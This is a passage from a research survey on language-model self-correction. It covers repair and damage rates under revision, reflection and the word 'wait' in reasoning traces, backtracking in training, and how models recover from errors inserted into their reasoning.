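The gains were largest on SAT problems, where the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula is true. Values that work can be very hard to find, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. The next table compares SAT with BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and with multiple-choice questions from HLE, an expert-level exam. The repair and damage rates are calculated from the transitions the paper reports.

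| | First answer | Revised answer | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 on SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 on SAT | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro on BBEH (open answers) | 80.9% | 82.3% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 on BBEH (multiple choice) | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed none of its right answers to wrong ones on SAT, but it did so for more than a third of them on the multiple-choice questions. So the same model can review its answers reliably on one task and poorly on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than a quarter of its right answers on HLE but corrected enough wrong ones to gain about one point overall.

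Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easy it is to check answers on each BBEH subtask. Subtasks rated easier to check tended to have larger average gains from revision (rank correlation 0.65). This fits the exceptions that Kamoi and colleagues identified two years earlier. But the study did not compare revision with fresh attempts using the same amount of computation, so part of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

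Reasoning models may have less to gain from a separate review because they already re-examine their work before answering. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) gives this explanation for the marginal gains it found with DeepSeek-V3, which it classes as a reasoning model. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) lends the explanation some support. It found that other models have difficulty correcting errors placed in their own output, but that reasoning models mostly do not. However, a high score on the first attempt would also limit the gain, even if the model did no checking while reasoning.

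Asking a model to review its work no longer reliably lowers its score, as it did in 2023. Review can help a lot on tasks where answers are easy to check. On harder questions, current evidence shows small net gains and, for some models, a high damage rate.

### Revision without a single right answer

Most of these tests have one right answer or a mechanical check. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more open task: writing new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

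Each new item needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy a published item. Three language models judged each item, and it failed if any of them objected. The pass rate rose from 23% to 44% after the models writing the items reflected on their failures and tried again.

This test gave the models some feedback by telling them which items had failed. They rewrote only those items, so the score could not go down. About 27% of the rewrites passed, slightly more than the 23% of first attempts. When the models had to invent items, 13% of rewrites passed, compared with 17% of first attempts. When they could look for existing trick questions, 44% of rewrites passed, compared with 29% of first attempts. Reflection may have helped in the second case, but the comparison is rough because the items that failed may have come from harder versions of the task.

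When a rewrite failed, it had the same kind of fault as the original 85% of the time, but Weatherhead and colleagues would have expected 75% by chance because a few kinds of fault were so common. The five reasoning models improved no more than the other three, with both groups gaining about 22 points on average.

### Keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, describe revision with two numbers. The confidence level, CL, is one minus the damage rate, and the critique score, CS, is the repair rate. Despite its name, CL does not measure how sure the model is. In these terms, the earlier formula for the net gain becomes

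next accuracy = CL × accuracy + CS × (1 − accuracy)

Prompts that raise CS tend to lower CL, and vice versa, so making a model more willing to change its answers helps only if it can tell which ones to change. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B the GSM8K questions again, CL was 91.7% and CS was 44.9%. A prompt that encouraged criticism raised CS to 47.9% but lowered CL to 77.7%. A prompt that encouraged confidence raised CL to 93.5% but lowered CS to 32.9%.

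If CL and CS stay the same in every round, accuracy approaches the level at which repairs and damage balance, just as slips and returns did in the calculation for long traces:

limit = CS ÷ (1 − CL + CS)

Yang and colleagues' 2025 paper on repeated revision points out that this limit does not depend on the accuracy of the first attempt. Each round multiplies the distance between the current accuracy and the limit by CL − CS. If an answer key prevents the model from changing any correct answer to a wrong one, CL is 1 and the limit is 100% for any CS above zero, so a method that uses the key will look good as long as the model corrects some wrong answers.

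A single revision raises accuracy if the model starts below the limit and lowers it if the model starts above. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B's limit was about 84%, and its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo's limit was about 88%, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%.

Kumar and colleagues report the transitions needed to calculate the limit for Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The table gives them for the original model with two kinds of review prompt, and for the model after reinforcement learning to improve its second attempts.

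| | Untrained, plain review prompt | Untrained, *Self-Refine* prompts | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First accuracy | 52.6% | 52.8% | 60.0% |
| Repaired (share of all problems) | 4.6% | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| Damaged (share of all problems) | 15.8% | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| CL | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| CS | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Limit | 24% | 46% | 86% |

The limit for the untrained model with the plain prompt is 0.097 ÷ (0.300 + 0.097), or about 24%. Changing only the prompts nearly doubles it, so the limit depends on both the model and the prompt.

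Most of the difference after training comes from the model changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. Combining the trained model's CL with the untrained model's CS would give a limit of 81%, while combining the trained CS with the untrained CL would give only 33%.

### Why the limits are uncertain

The limits of 24% and 86% are extrapolations from one round of revision. If the rates stayed constant, the trained model would reach about 76% after five rounds and would need 18 rounds to get within one percentage point of its 86% limit. Kumar and colleagues trained it for only one round of correction and warn that later rounds may work less well.

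Some evidence supports constant rates. Besides the close fit over five rounds mentioned earlier, Yang and colleagues found that accuracy ended at about the same level wherever it started. Those tests used older models and showed the model only its latest answer in each round.

The main reason for doubt is that some problems are harder to repair than others. The model fixes the easier ones first, so more and more of the remaining wrong answers are ones it cannot fix. Suppose that the trained Gemini model can never solve half of the problems it first got wrong, and has a 29% chance of repairing each of the others. In the first round, it would repair 5.8% of all problems, which is the measured rate. If the damage rate stayed the same, accuracy would then level off at about 74% instead of 86%. We cannot distinguish between these two cases from a single round.

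Shrinking gains don't show that the rates change between rounds, because constant rates also produce shrinking gains. In *Self-Refine*, three rounds of revision on a task that requires using given concepts added 11.3, 6.4 and 3.0 points. Each gain was roughly half the one before, a pattern that a constant-rate model could produce. The model fails only if gains shrink faster than it allows.

That seems to have happened with the strongest model in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*. DeepSeek's model repaired 5 of its 30 wrong answers in one review. At that rate, three rounds would have repaired about 13, but they repaired only 6. For GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, the same calculation gives 102 and 95 repairs, fairly close to the 114 and 90 observed. The paper suggests that DeepSeek's errors were harder to fix because more came from misreading the problem or faulty logic, and fewer from arithmetic.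 However, thirty errors is a small sample, and the models classified their own errors.

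## What backtracking in a reasoning trace contributes

Within a trace, a reasoning model may recheck a result or backtrack, which means dropping a line of work and returning to an earlier point. To see whether this changes anything, researchers first have to find the answers the model considered along the way.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) did this for eight open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Some had learned to reason by reinforcement learning, and others by imitating a stronger model's traces (distillation). Each model wrote 3,427 traces on five sets of mathematics problems: the 2024 and 2025 AIME (32 traces per problem), the easier AMC competition (four per problem), and Olympiad Bench and MATH500 (one per problem).

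Another language model then read each trace line by line and recorded every candidate answer, meaning any line that answered the whole problem or left only a trivial step. For example, if a problem asks for the remainder when *N* is divided by 1,000, a line that gives the value of *N* is a candidate. A separate program checked whether each candidate was right. Four people reviewed 426 candidates from 100 traces and accepted about 94%. Changing the extracting model or its instructions had little effect on where the first candidate appeared.

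### What happens after the first answer

Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the existing answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. Kang and colleagues report that the text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), although the average counts in their appendix give about 15% to 41%. This additional text raised the models' accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

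The 2% figure makes correction look rarer than it is because it is a share of all reflections, most of which follow an answer that is already right. The extracting model also recorded every restatement, so a trace that repeats a right answer five times adds five confirmations. The results for one model, Qwen3-8B, show how much this matters. The last column divides the net gain by the share of first answers that were wrong. This gives a lower bound on the repair rate, because changing right answers to wrong ones reduces the net gain.

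| | First answer right | Final answer right | Candidates per trace | Net gain ÷ wrong first answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 4.3 | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 3.7 | 9% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 5.8 | 14% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 6.1 | 28% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 6.9 | 67% |

On MATH500, 100 traces contain about 590 reflections and show a net gain of about five correct answers. Fewer than 1% of the reflections would have to correct an answer to produce that gain, which equals two thirds of the wrong first answers. Some of these repairs may not be real. The reviewers rejected about 6% of the extracted candidates, and only 7.8% of first answers on MATH500 were marked wrong, so a few misread answers could account for much of the gain.

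The value of reflection also varied between problem sets. Reflection raised the scores of all eight models on Olympiad Bench, by 3.4 to 8.6 points. On the 2024 AIME, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.1. Models also produced more candidate answers on easy problems than on hard ones, so they did not do most of their rechecking on the problems where first answers were most often wrong.

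In a more direct test, Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect the first candidate answer and stopped Qwen3-8B there. This saved 29.9% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, or about a quarter more wrong answers. Letting the model continue to a third candidate on problems that seemed likely to need it reduced the loss from 3.8 points to 2.9. Most reflection can therefore be removed with a modest loss of accuracy.

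The study's main limit is that it counts nothing before the first candidate answer. In the earlier example of the notebooks and pens, the model gives a wrong total of $24 before it corrects the price of the pens, so this method would count the correction. If the model had corrected the price before giving a total, the method would have missed it. About 59% to 85% of the tokens come before the first candidate answer, and they may contain any number of false starts and corrections.

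d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked at changes of strategy in the middle of a trace. In more than a million traces, such changes were rare, did not become more common with training, and seldom improved accuracy. This makes it less likely that *First Try Matters* overlooked a large benefit, but it doesn't rule it out. Fixing an arithmetic slip need not involve a change of strategy. Models may also change strategy mostly when they are already struggling, in which case low accuracy after a change says little about its effect. When the researchers triggered a change themselves at points where the model was very uncertain, accuracy did improve reliably.

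### Why models recheck right answers

Some rechecking may have little to do with errors. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that a model forms a quick guess when it reads the question, then keeps reflecting if its reasoning leads to a different answer. To measure the guess, they had models answer each question 64 times without reasoning. They then split the questions into two halves by how far these guesses were from the answer the model reached after reasoning. In tests with three models on letter counting, logic puzzles and the 2024 AIME, traces were 21% to 43% longer for the half with the larger gap.

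In another experiment, deleting the question from the context as soon as a distilled 14-billion-parameter model reached a first answer removed 31% to 53% of its remaining reasoning. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point on letter counting and rose by two points on the logic puzzles. On the 2024 AIME it rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, a difference of one problem.

Deleting the question also makes an answer harder to check, so shorter traces are not strong evidence for the first-guess explanation. The accuracy results are more informative and suggest that much of the rechecking that disappeared had not been correcting mistakes, which agrees with what Kang and colleagues found by a different method.

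### Training on traces with more reflection

If reflection seldom changes an answer, it is unclear why models trained on long, reflective traces do better. Kang and colleagues tested this with six training sets of 28 million tokens each, cutting traces at the first candidate answer for one set, at the second for the next, and so on up to the sixth. The model that had written each trace then finished it from the cut so that it did not end abruptly. Because longer traces use more tokens, the first set had 6,754 problems and the sixth had only 3,405.

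The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set. With traces written by Qwen3-8B, training on traces cut at the sixth candidate answer gave 4.05 points more accuracy than training on traces cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later reflection for 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, better first answers contributed 2.65 points and later reflection 1.15.

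This experiment could hardly have taught the models to correct mistakes, because all the traces solved the problem, even those cut at the first candidate answer, and the additional candidates were mostly confirmations. To address this, the researchers ran a second experiment on about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written both a trace with a correction and a trace with only confirmations. They varied the share of traces with corrections from none to all. The chance that a wrong candidate was followed by a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen, with no upward trend, and accuracy hardly changed.

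Reinforcement learning also mainly improved the first answer. In two models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after this training, first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of later reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

However, a correct first answer may still have involved recovery. If training taught a model to catch its mistakes before stating a result, this method would record the improvement as better first answers. The cutting experiment gives some evidence that this didn't happen, because the number of tokens before the first answer stayed about the same, and more backtracking there would normally have increased it.

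### The "aha moment" and its critics

*DeepSeek-R1* is a major source of the idea that reinforcement learning teaches models to reconsider. It describes R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, without example traces. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its use of ten reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

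Both trends have other possible explanations. The traces grew longer during training, so part of the increase in reflective words may be due to there being more text. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, close to when "wait" became common.

DeepSeek's best-known example of backtracking comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. While solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x, the model squares both sides twice and reaches a fourth-degree equation. It then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again. The printed excerpt shows the model re-examining its work but not recovering from a mistake, because the algebra before the restart is correct and the lines after it repeat the same first steps. The excerpt omits some text and stops before the answer, so the missing part may contain an error.

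Critics questioned whether the behaviour was new. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, already wrote "aha" and "wait" on some of 500 mathematics problems. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflection was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy. Comparing accuracy with and without reflection has the same weakness as the comparison for changes of strategy, because harder problems may cause both more reflection and more wrong answers.

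Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, tested how readily a pretrained model reflects. On its own, Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in 0.6% of its responses. When they gave it the opening of a distilled model's trace, up to just before the first "wait", it reflected 18.6% of the time. The distilled model did so almost every time. Reinforcement learning and distillation therefore seem to make an existing but rare behaviour common.

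### Backtracking as preparation for reinforcement learning

The best evidence that backtracking matters comes from experiments on how models learn. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The models started with similarly low scores, but after the same reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

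Before this training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama. To test whether this explained the gap, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on a small set of example solutions that contained backtracking, on its own or with other habits such as checking. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or outperformed Qwen. Examples with the right habits but wrong final answers worked just as well. Examples filled with meaningless placeholder text of the same length left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so longer responses alone don't explain the improvement.

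The effect also appeared with training data from outside the game. The researchers selected mathematical web pages that showed many of these habits, rewrote them as worked problems, and continued Llama's pretraining on them. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen, while a version trained on pages with few such habits improved little.

Countdown suits backtracking because the player has to try many combinations and can easily see when one misses the target. A combination can miss the target even if its arithmetic is correct, so a miss is not an error in the sense used so far. The experiments show that a habit of abandoning failed attempts helps small models learn this kind of search, but they did not test whether it helps a model find a mistake in a long derivation.

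Reinforcement learning can also change how a model backtracks. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), a model learned Countdown from complete records of a systematic search, including the dead ends. After reinforcement learning, it no longer made the same number of mistakes as the search procedure it had copied, which the paper interprets as the discovery of new strategies.

These results are compatible with *First Try Matters*. In Countdown, most backtracking happens before the model has an answer that reaches the target, the part of a trace that Kang and colleagues did not examine. Both papers also found that traces can be useful for training even if they do not show successful corrections.

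### Where "wait" comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of open models. They looked at 18 cases in which developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model that hardly used the word. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 42.9 points. In 17 of the 18 cases, "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. One of these models improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. (Its starting score was low partly because of the prompt format.)

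Models usually learned to use "wait" from their training data. Of 14 models that started without the word and then learned from reasoning traces, 13 began using it. In OLMo-3, whose developers released checkpoints from every training stage, "wait" was almost absent after the main pretraining. It rose to about four uses per 1,000 tokens in the next stage, when the training data included reasoning traces.

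The effect of reinforcement learning on a model's inherited use of "wait" depended on the training recipe. The OLMo-3 developers' recipe raised the word's frequency from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens, but a different recipe that Kou and colleagues applied to the same model did not increase it. In another test, Kou and colleagues taught a small model to open its sentences with "Wait" and then trained it by reinforcement learning. The word disappeared while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Many of the model's early responses had hit the length limit and received no reward, which could have favoured shorter traces without "wait". However, the word also disappeared in a control run with a higher limit.

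R1-Zero's base model already used "wait", so R1-Zero appears to fit the pattern of training making an existing word more common. This is an inference, because the largest models in these reinforcement learning comparisons had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than R1-Zero.

The word "wait" can still carry information. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions with and without an inserted arithmetic error. Before the developers' reinforcement learning, "wait" soon followed 47.1% of the wrong solutions and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterward, those rates were 73.7% and 25.4%. The model had become better at flagging errors, but it also raised more false alarms.

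### Removing and adding marker words

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) stopped models from writing 17 words, including "wait", "but", "however" and "check". For three models trained with reinforcement learning, this shortened traces on competition mathematics by 13% to 31% and changed accuracy by about −2 to +6 points. Some of the accuracy gains may have come from the length limit, because shorter traces were more likely to finish within 32,768 tokens and any longer trace counted as wrong.

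On four sets of questions about images, however, both models tested lost accuracy on all four sets, by up to 7.25 points. Distilled versions of Qwen3 lost more than 12 points on the 2025 AIME, while the 32-billion-parameter version trained by reinforcement learning lost about 2. Wang and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend more on these words. But the distilled versions were smaller, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so size could explain part of the difference.

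A lighter intervention did not harm an even smaller distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) blocked "wait" only where the model gave it a low probability, which is typical of reflections that only reaffirm earlier work. With a suitable threshold, the model wrote less and scored higher. It could still use other words to begin a reflection where one was needed.

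Adding "wait" has less consistent effects. Zhu and colleagues appended it when a model was about to finish, to make it continue. Across 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks, accuracy rose in nine and fell in six. For one distilled model with 7 billion parameters, output on the 2024 AIME more than doubled in length while accuracy fell from 55.8% to 54.5%. These were ordinary traces, which often contained no error to find, whereas other tests insert an error and place "wait" right after it.

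The same researchers also adjusted the models' internal activity in a direction associated with reflection, without inserting any words. This raised accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations. For the 7-billion-parameter model on the AIME, accuracy rose to 58.2%, with much less additional text than appending "wait" had produced. Encouraging reflection this way worked better than appending "wait", though the gain may partly come from tuning and extra computation, since the researchers chose the strength of the adjustment using a tenth of the data and outputs still became longer.

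### Words, behaviour and accuracy

Models can re-examine their work without using marker words. Late in its training on Countdown, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions a replication of R1-Zero's training in which the model corrected itself in complex ways without writing in the "wait, wait" style. With the 17 words blocked, one of Wang and colleagues' models still identified a false solution to an equation, discarded it and checked the result. The findings on where "wait" comes from and what happens without it therefore concern only the word, and do not show that recovery is unnecessary or that reinforcement learning cannot teach it. They also make a count of "wait" a poor basis for a reward.

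Backtracking is harder to measure. Gandhi and colleagues used a language model to label it, as many studies do. Kou and colleagues compared two language-model judges with human experts on 60 sentences that OLMo-3 wrote before and after reinforcement learning. According to the experts, the share of sentences that revised earlier work rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One judge's labels showed it falling from 26.0% to 12.9%, while the other's roughly matched the experts'. Gandhi and colleagues' main result doesn't depend on such labels, because they controlled which habits the example solutions contained and measured accuracy in the game.

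Only some of the experiments directly address accuracy. Stopping at the first answer lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 3.8 points, the clearest estimate of what later re-examination contributes. No comparable estimate exists for backtracking before the first answer, where models write most of their text and where the Countdown results suggest backtracking may matter most.

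## Recovery from errors inserted into a trace

In an ordinary trace, researchers rarely know where the mistakes are, so they can't easily count how many the model repaired. One solution is to insert a mistake, so that they know what is wrong and where, and can see what the model does next.

### How the method works

In a typical experiment, the researcher cuts off a correct trace at a chosen point and either makes the last remaining step wrong or adds a wrong one. The model receives this text as the start of its own reasoning, without the marker that normally ends it, and continues from there. A program then checks the final answer.

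Aravindan and Kejriwal give a simple example in *Fragile Thoughts* (2026). Mark has 14 buttons, a friend gives him three times as many, and another friend takes half of the total. Mark has 42 + 14 = 56 buttons before the second friend takes half, but the researchers changed 56 to 54 in the partial solution. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28.

Studies measure recovery in different ways. Some compare accuracy with and without the inserted text. Others use only problems the model can solve, and report how many it still solves after the insertion. A third group samples eight continuations per problem and counts the problem as recovered if at least five are right. This last method can make recovery look more reliable than it is. If each continuation has an 80% chance of being right, about 94% of problems count as recovered, and with a 90% chance, 99.5% do.

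### A single altered step

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, used the five-out-of-eight score. They took correct traces from nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and altered each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length. Each model continued only its own traces. They used problems that all nine models had solved: 600 in competition mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic.

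The traces were altered in seven ways. Three were meant to mislead: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, and the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other two kept the reasoning sound by adding a correct step from another model or paraphrasing the trace so far.

Most models recovered almost every time. The smallest model did worst, and early alterations did more harm than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps with their own reasoning in between.

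However, some of the supposedly wrong steps may have been correct. Another language model wrote them, and the example printed in the paper is correct. The problem asks for a two-digit number that, with a 5 placed in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times the original. The step only restates this, saying that the new number is 500 plus the original, "which is 12 less than 9 times the original number". If many of the steps were like this, the paper overstates recovery from errors.

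The models also wrote more text to recover. After a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote traces 9% to 32% longer than the originals. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote nearly five times as much, but it did the same after a correct step, so the error was not the main cause. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened traces by at least 53%, and by 665% for the smallest model.

Paraphrasing caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, even though it introduced no error. In unaltered traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about earlier reasoning. Paraphrasing removed many such expressions, and the figure after a paraphrase was under 8%. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover. Their conclusion is plausible, but the paraphrase also made the writing more direct in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of doubt.

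### Whole passages of unhelpful reasoning

Models did much worse when the inserted text was longer and came at the very beginning. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on questions in mathematics, science and programming. They started each trace with one of four kinds of passage:

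- rambling with no information about the problem
- reasoning about a completely different question
- reasoning about a slightly changed version of the question
- an attempt at the right question that reached a wrong answer

The wrong attempts came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which tried each question five times. The researchers used only questions the model got wrong at least once.

The models first judged whether each passage was helpful. The larger models almost always recognised the irrelevant passages. They were much worse at recognising wrong attempts, and were better at solving the same questions from scratch than at spotting them.

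Newer reasoning models can be better at finding errors when asked. Von Recum and colleagues repeated a test by Tyen and colleagues in which models look for the first mistake in a puzzle solution. OpenAI's o3 located it in 64% to 92% of cases, depending on the puzzle, compared with 17% to 62% for GPT-4.

When Yang and colleagues put the same passages at the start of the models' own reasoning, accuracy fell for all four kinds, by as much as 92% of its original value. Models that could identify a passage as irrelevant when asked often followed it when it appeared in their own trace.

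The researchers read 60 traces from the 70-billion-parameter model that began with the first tenth of an irrelevant passage. Among the 30 successful traces, the model identified the topic as wrong in 16, returned to the question only in its final response in 9, and was right by chance in 5. In 28 of the 30 failed traces, it continued with the irrelevant topic. It re-examined its work in 29 of the 30 failures, but checked only details of the wrong problem.

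Larger models were worse at recovering from these short irrelevant passages. The smallest distilled model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, and two other model families showed a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to follow the inserted text.

### Distractions from the model's own reasoning

The passages in that study often came from other models. Li and Goyal (2026), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, instead distracted each of 15 open models with its own reasoning about a different question. They inserted the first fifth of that reasoning at the start of the trace or 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the way through.

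The table gives the mathematics results for some of the models. The middle column covers problems that all 15 models solved in eight out of eight attempts. The last column covers problems chosen separately for each model from those it had solved.

| Model | Average benchmark score | Recovery on shared problems | Recovery on its own set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% | 25.3% |
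| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 79.7% | 62.6% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% | 74.6% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5% | 60.6% | 38.6% |

AM-Thinking-32B had the best benchmark score and the second-worst recovery. Average recovery on the shared problems was 74.9% across all 15 models in mathematics and 59.1% across 14 of them in programming. Li and Goyal describe stronger models as often more fragile, but in mathematics the low recovery rates of AM-Thinking and LIMO account for much of this pattern. The other 13 models averaged about 82%, and the weakest model on the benchmarks was also among the worse at recovering. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor predictor of recovery.

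Training seems to matter more than size. Li and Goyal trained small models on correct traces from AM-Thinking, QwQ or Qwen3. The students reached similar benchmark scores, but those trained on AM-Thinking's traces recovered less often, as their teacher did. Reinforcement learning then closed the gap, perhaps because it exposes a model to its own failed attempts, though Li and Goyal did not test this explanation.

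In the opposite test, a stronger model supplied the opening of a correct solution to a problem that the tested model could rarely solve. No model solved more than 9.2% of the shared mathematics problems this way. Models sometimes rejected inserted reasoning that already contained the right answer. A test that uses only misleading text can't distinguish a model that recognises errors from one that abandons unfamiliar text, right or wrong.

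### The same error from the user and from the model

*Self-Correction Bench* tests whether a model's ability to correct an error depends on who appears to have made it. It puts the same wrong text either in the user's message or in the model's own response. If the model corrects the error only in the user's message, its failure to correct it in its own response can't be due to missing knowledge.

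The errors come from three sources: deliberately wrong answers to trivial questions such as 1 + 1, mistakes that a language model added to solutions from GSM8K, and real model errors from PRM800K. The table gives average accuracy for 14 models not using a reasoning mode. For the last column, the researcher added "Wait" after the error in the model's response.

| Source of errors | In the user's message | In the model's response | In the model's response, then "Wait" |
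|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The paper summarises the gap between the first two columns as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response ÷ accuracy with it in the user's message)

A value of 100% means the model never reaches the right answer when the error is in its own response, but sometimes does when the error is in the user's message. The average over the 14 models was 64.5%, and the value for Claude Sonnet 4 was 41.4%.

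Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. The 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better on GSM8K with the error in its own response (91.6% compared with 88.9%). Training data may explain the difference. The typical example in most of the ordinary fine-tuning datasets examined contained no marker words, while the medians in two large collections of reasoning traces were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on only 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%.

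The paper also measured how the model's internal activity differed between errors in its own response and errors in the user's message, then shifted that activity towards the state produced by an error in the user's message. For the same Llama model before fine-tuning, this raised accuracy on GSM8K errors in its own response from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%. The model could therefore correct many of these errors without new training or extra words.

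### Newer models and arithmetic errors

*Fragile Thoughts* tests more recent models on short partial solutions to GSM8K problems. In the main test, the researchers changed the result of one equation.

| Model | Correct partial solution | With an arithmetic error |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% |
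| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 18 points across 13 models. Other alterations did less harm. Leaving out steps lowered average accuracy by about 2 points, and adding irrelevant details lowered it by less than half a point. A false equation attributed to the problem's author lowered it by about 3 points, but the correct equation remained beside it.

Changing the units lowered scores by about 9 points, though the change did not always introduce an error. In one example, the altered solution gives 160 minutes as 9,600 seconds, the same length of time. Aravindan and Kejriwal note that many questions don't specify a unit for the answer, so some of the drop may reflect how they graded the answers.

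Some models referred to "the partial solution" when correcting it, which suggests they treated it as text someone had given them. If so, this test is closer to the one that puts the error in the user's message than to a test of recovery within a model's own trace.

### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once, as this summary shows.

| Study | Inserted text | Problems used | Result |
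|---|---|---|---|
| Von Recum and colleagues | Usually one step, after some of the model's own reasoning | Solved by all nine models | Nearly complete recovery in most cases |
| Yang and colleagues | Part or all of a trace, at the very beginning | Not limited to solved problems | Large losses for most kinds of passage |
| Li and Goyal | A fifth of a trace on another question | Solved every time by all 15 models | 74.9% recovery in mathematics |
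| *Self-Correction Bench* | A wrong answer or wrong reasoning | Not limited to solved problems | 64.5% blind spot without a reasoning mode |
| Aravindan and Kejriwal | One wrong equation | Grade-school problems | Average loss of 18 points, almost none for the best models |

An important difference between these experiments is how far the inserted text continues past the error. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, inserting a full passage about a slightly changed question did much more harm than inserting only its first tenth. A full passage also ends with an answer, so the model has to reopen a finished solution, which Kang and colleagues found models rarely do even in ordinary traces. By contrast, von Recum and colleagues usually required the model to reject only a single step.

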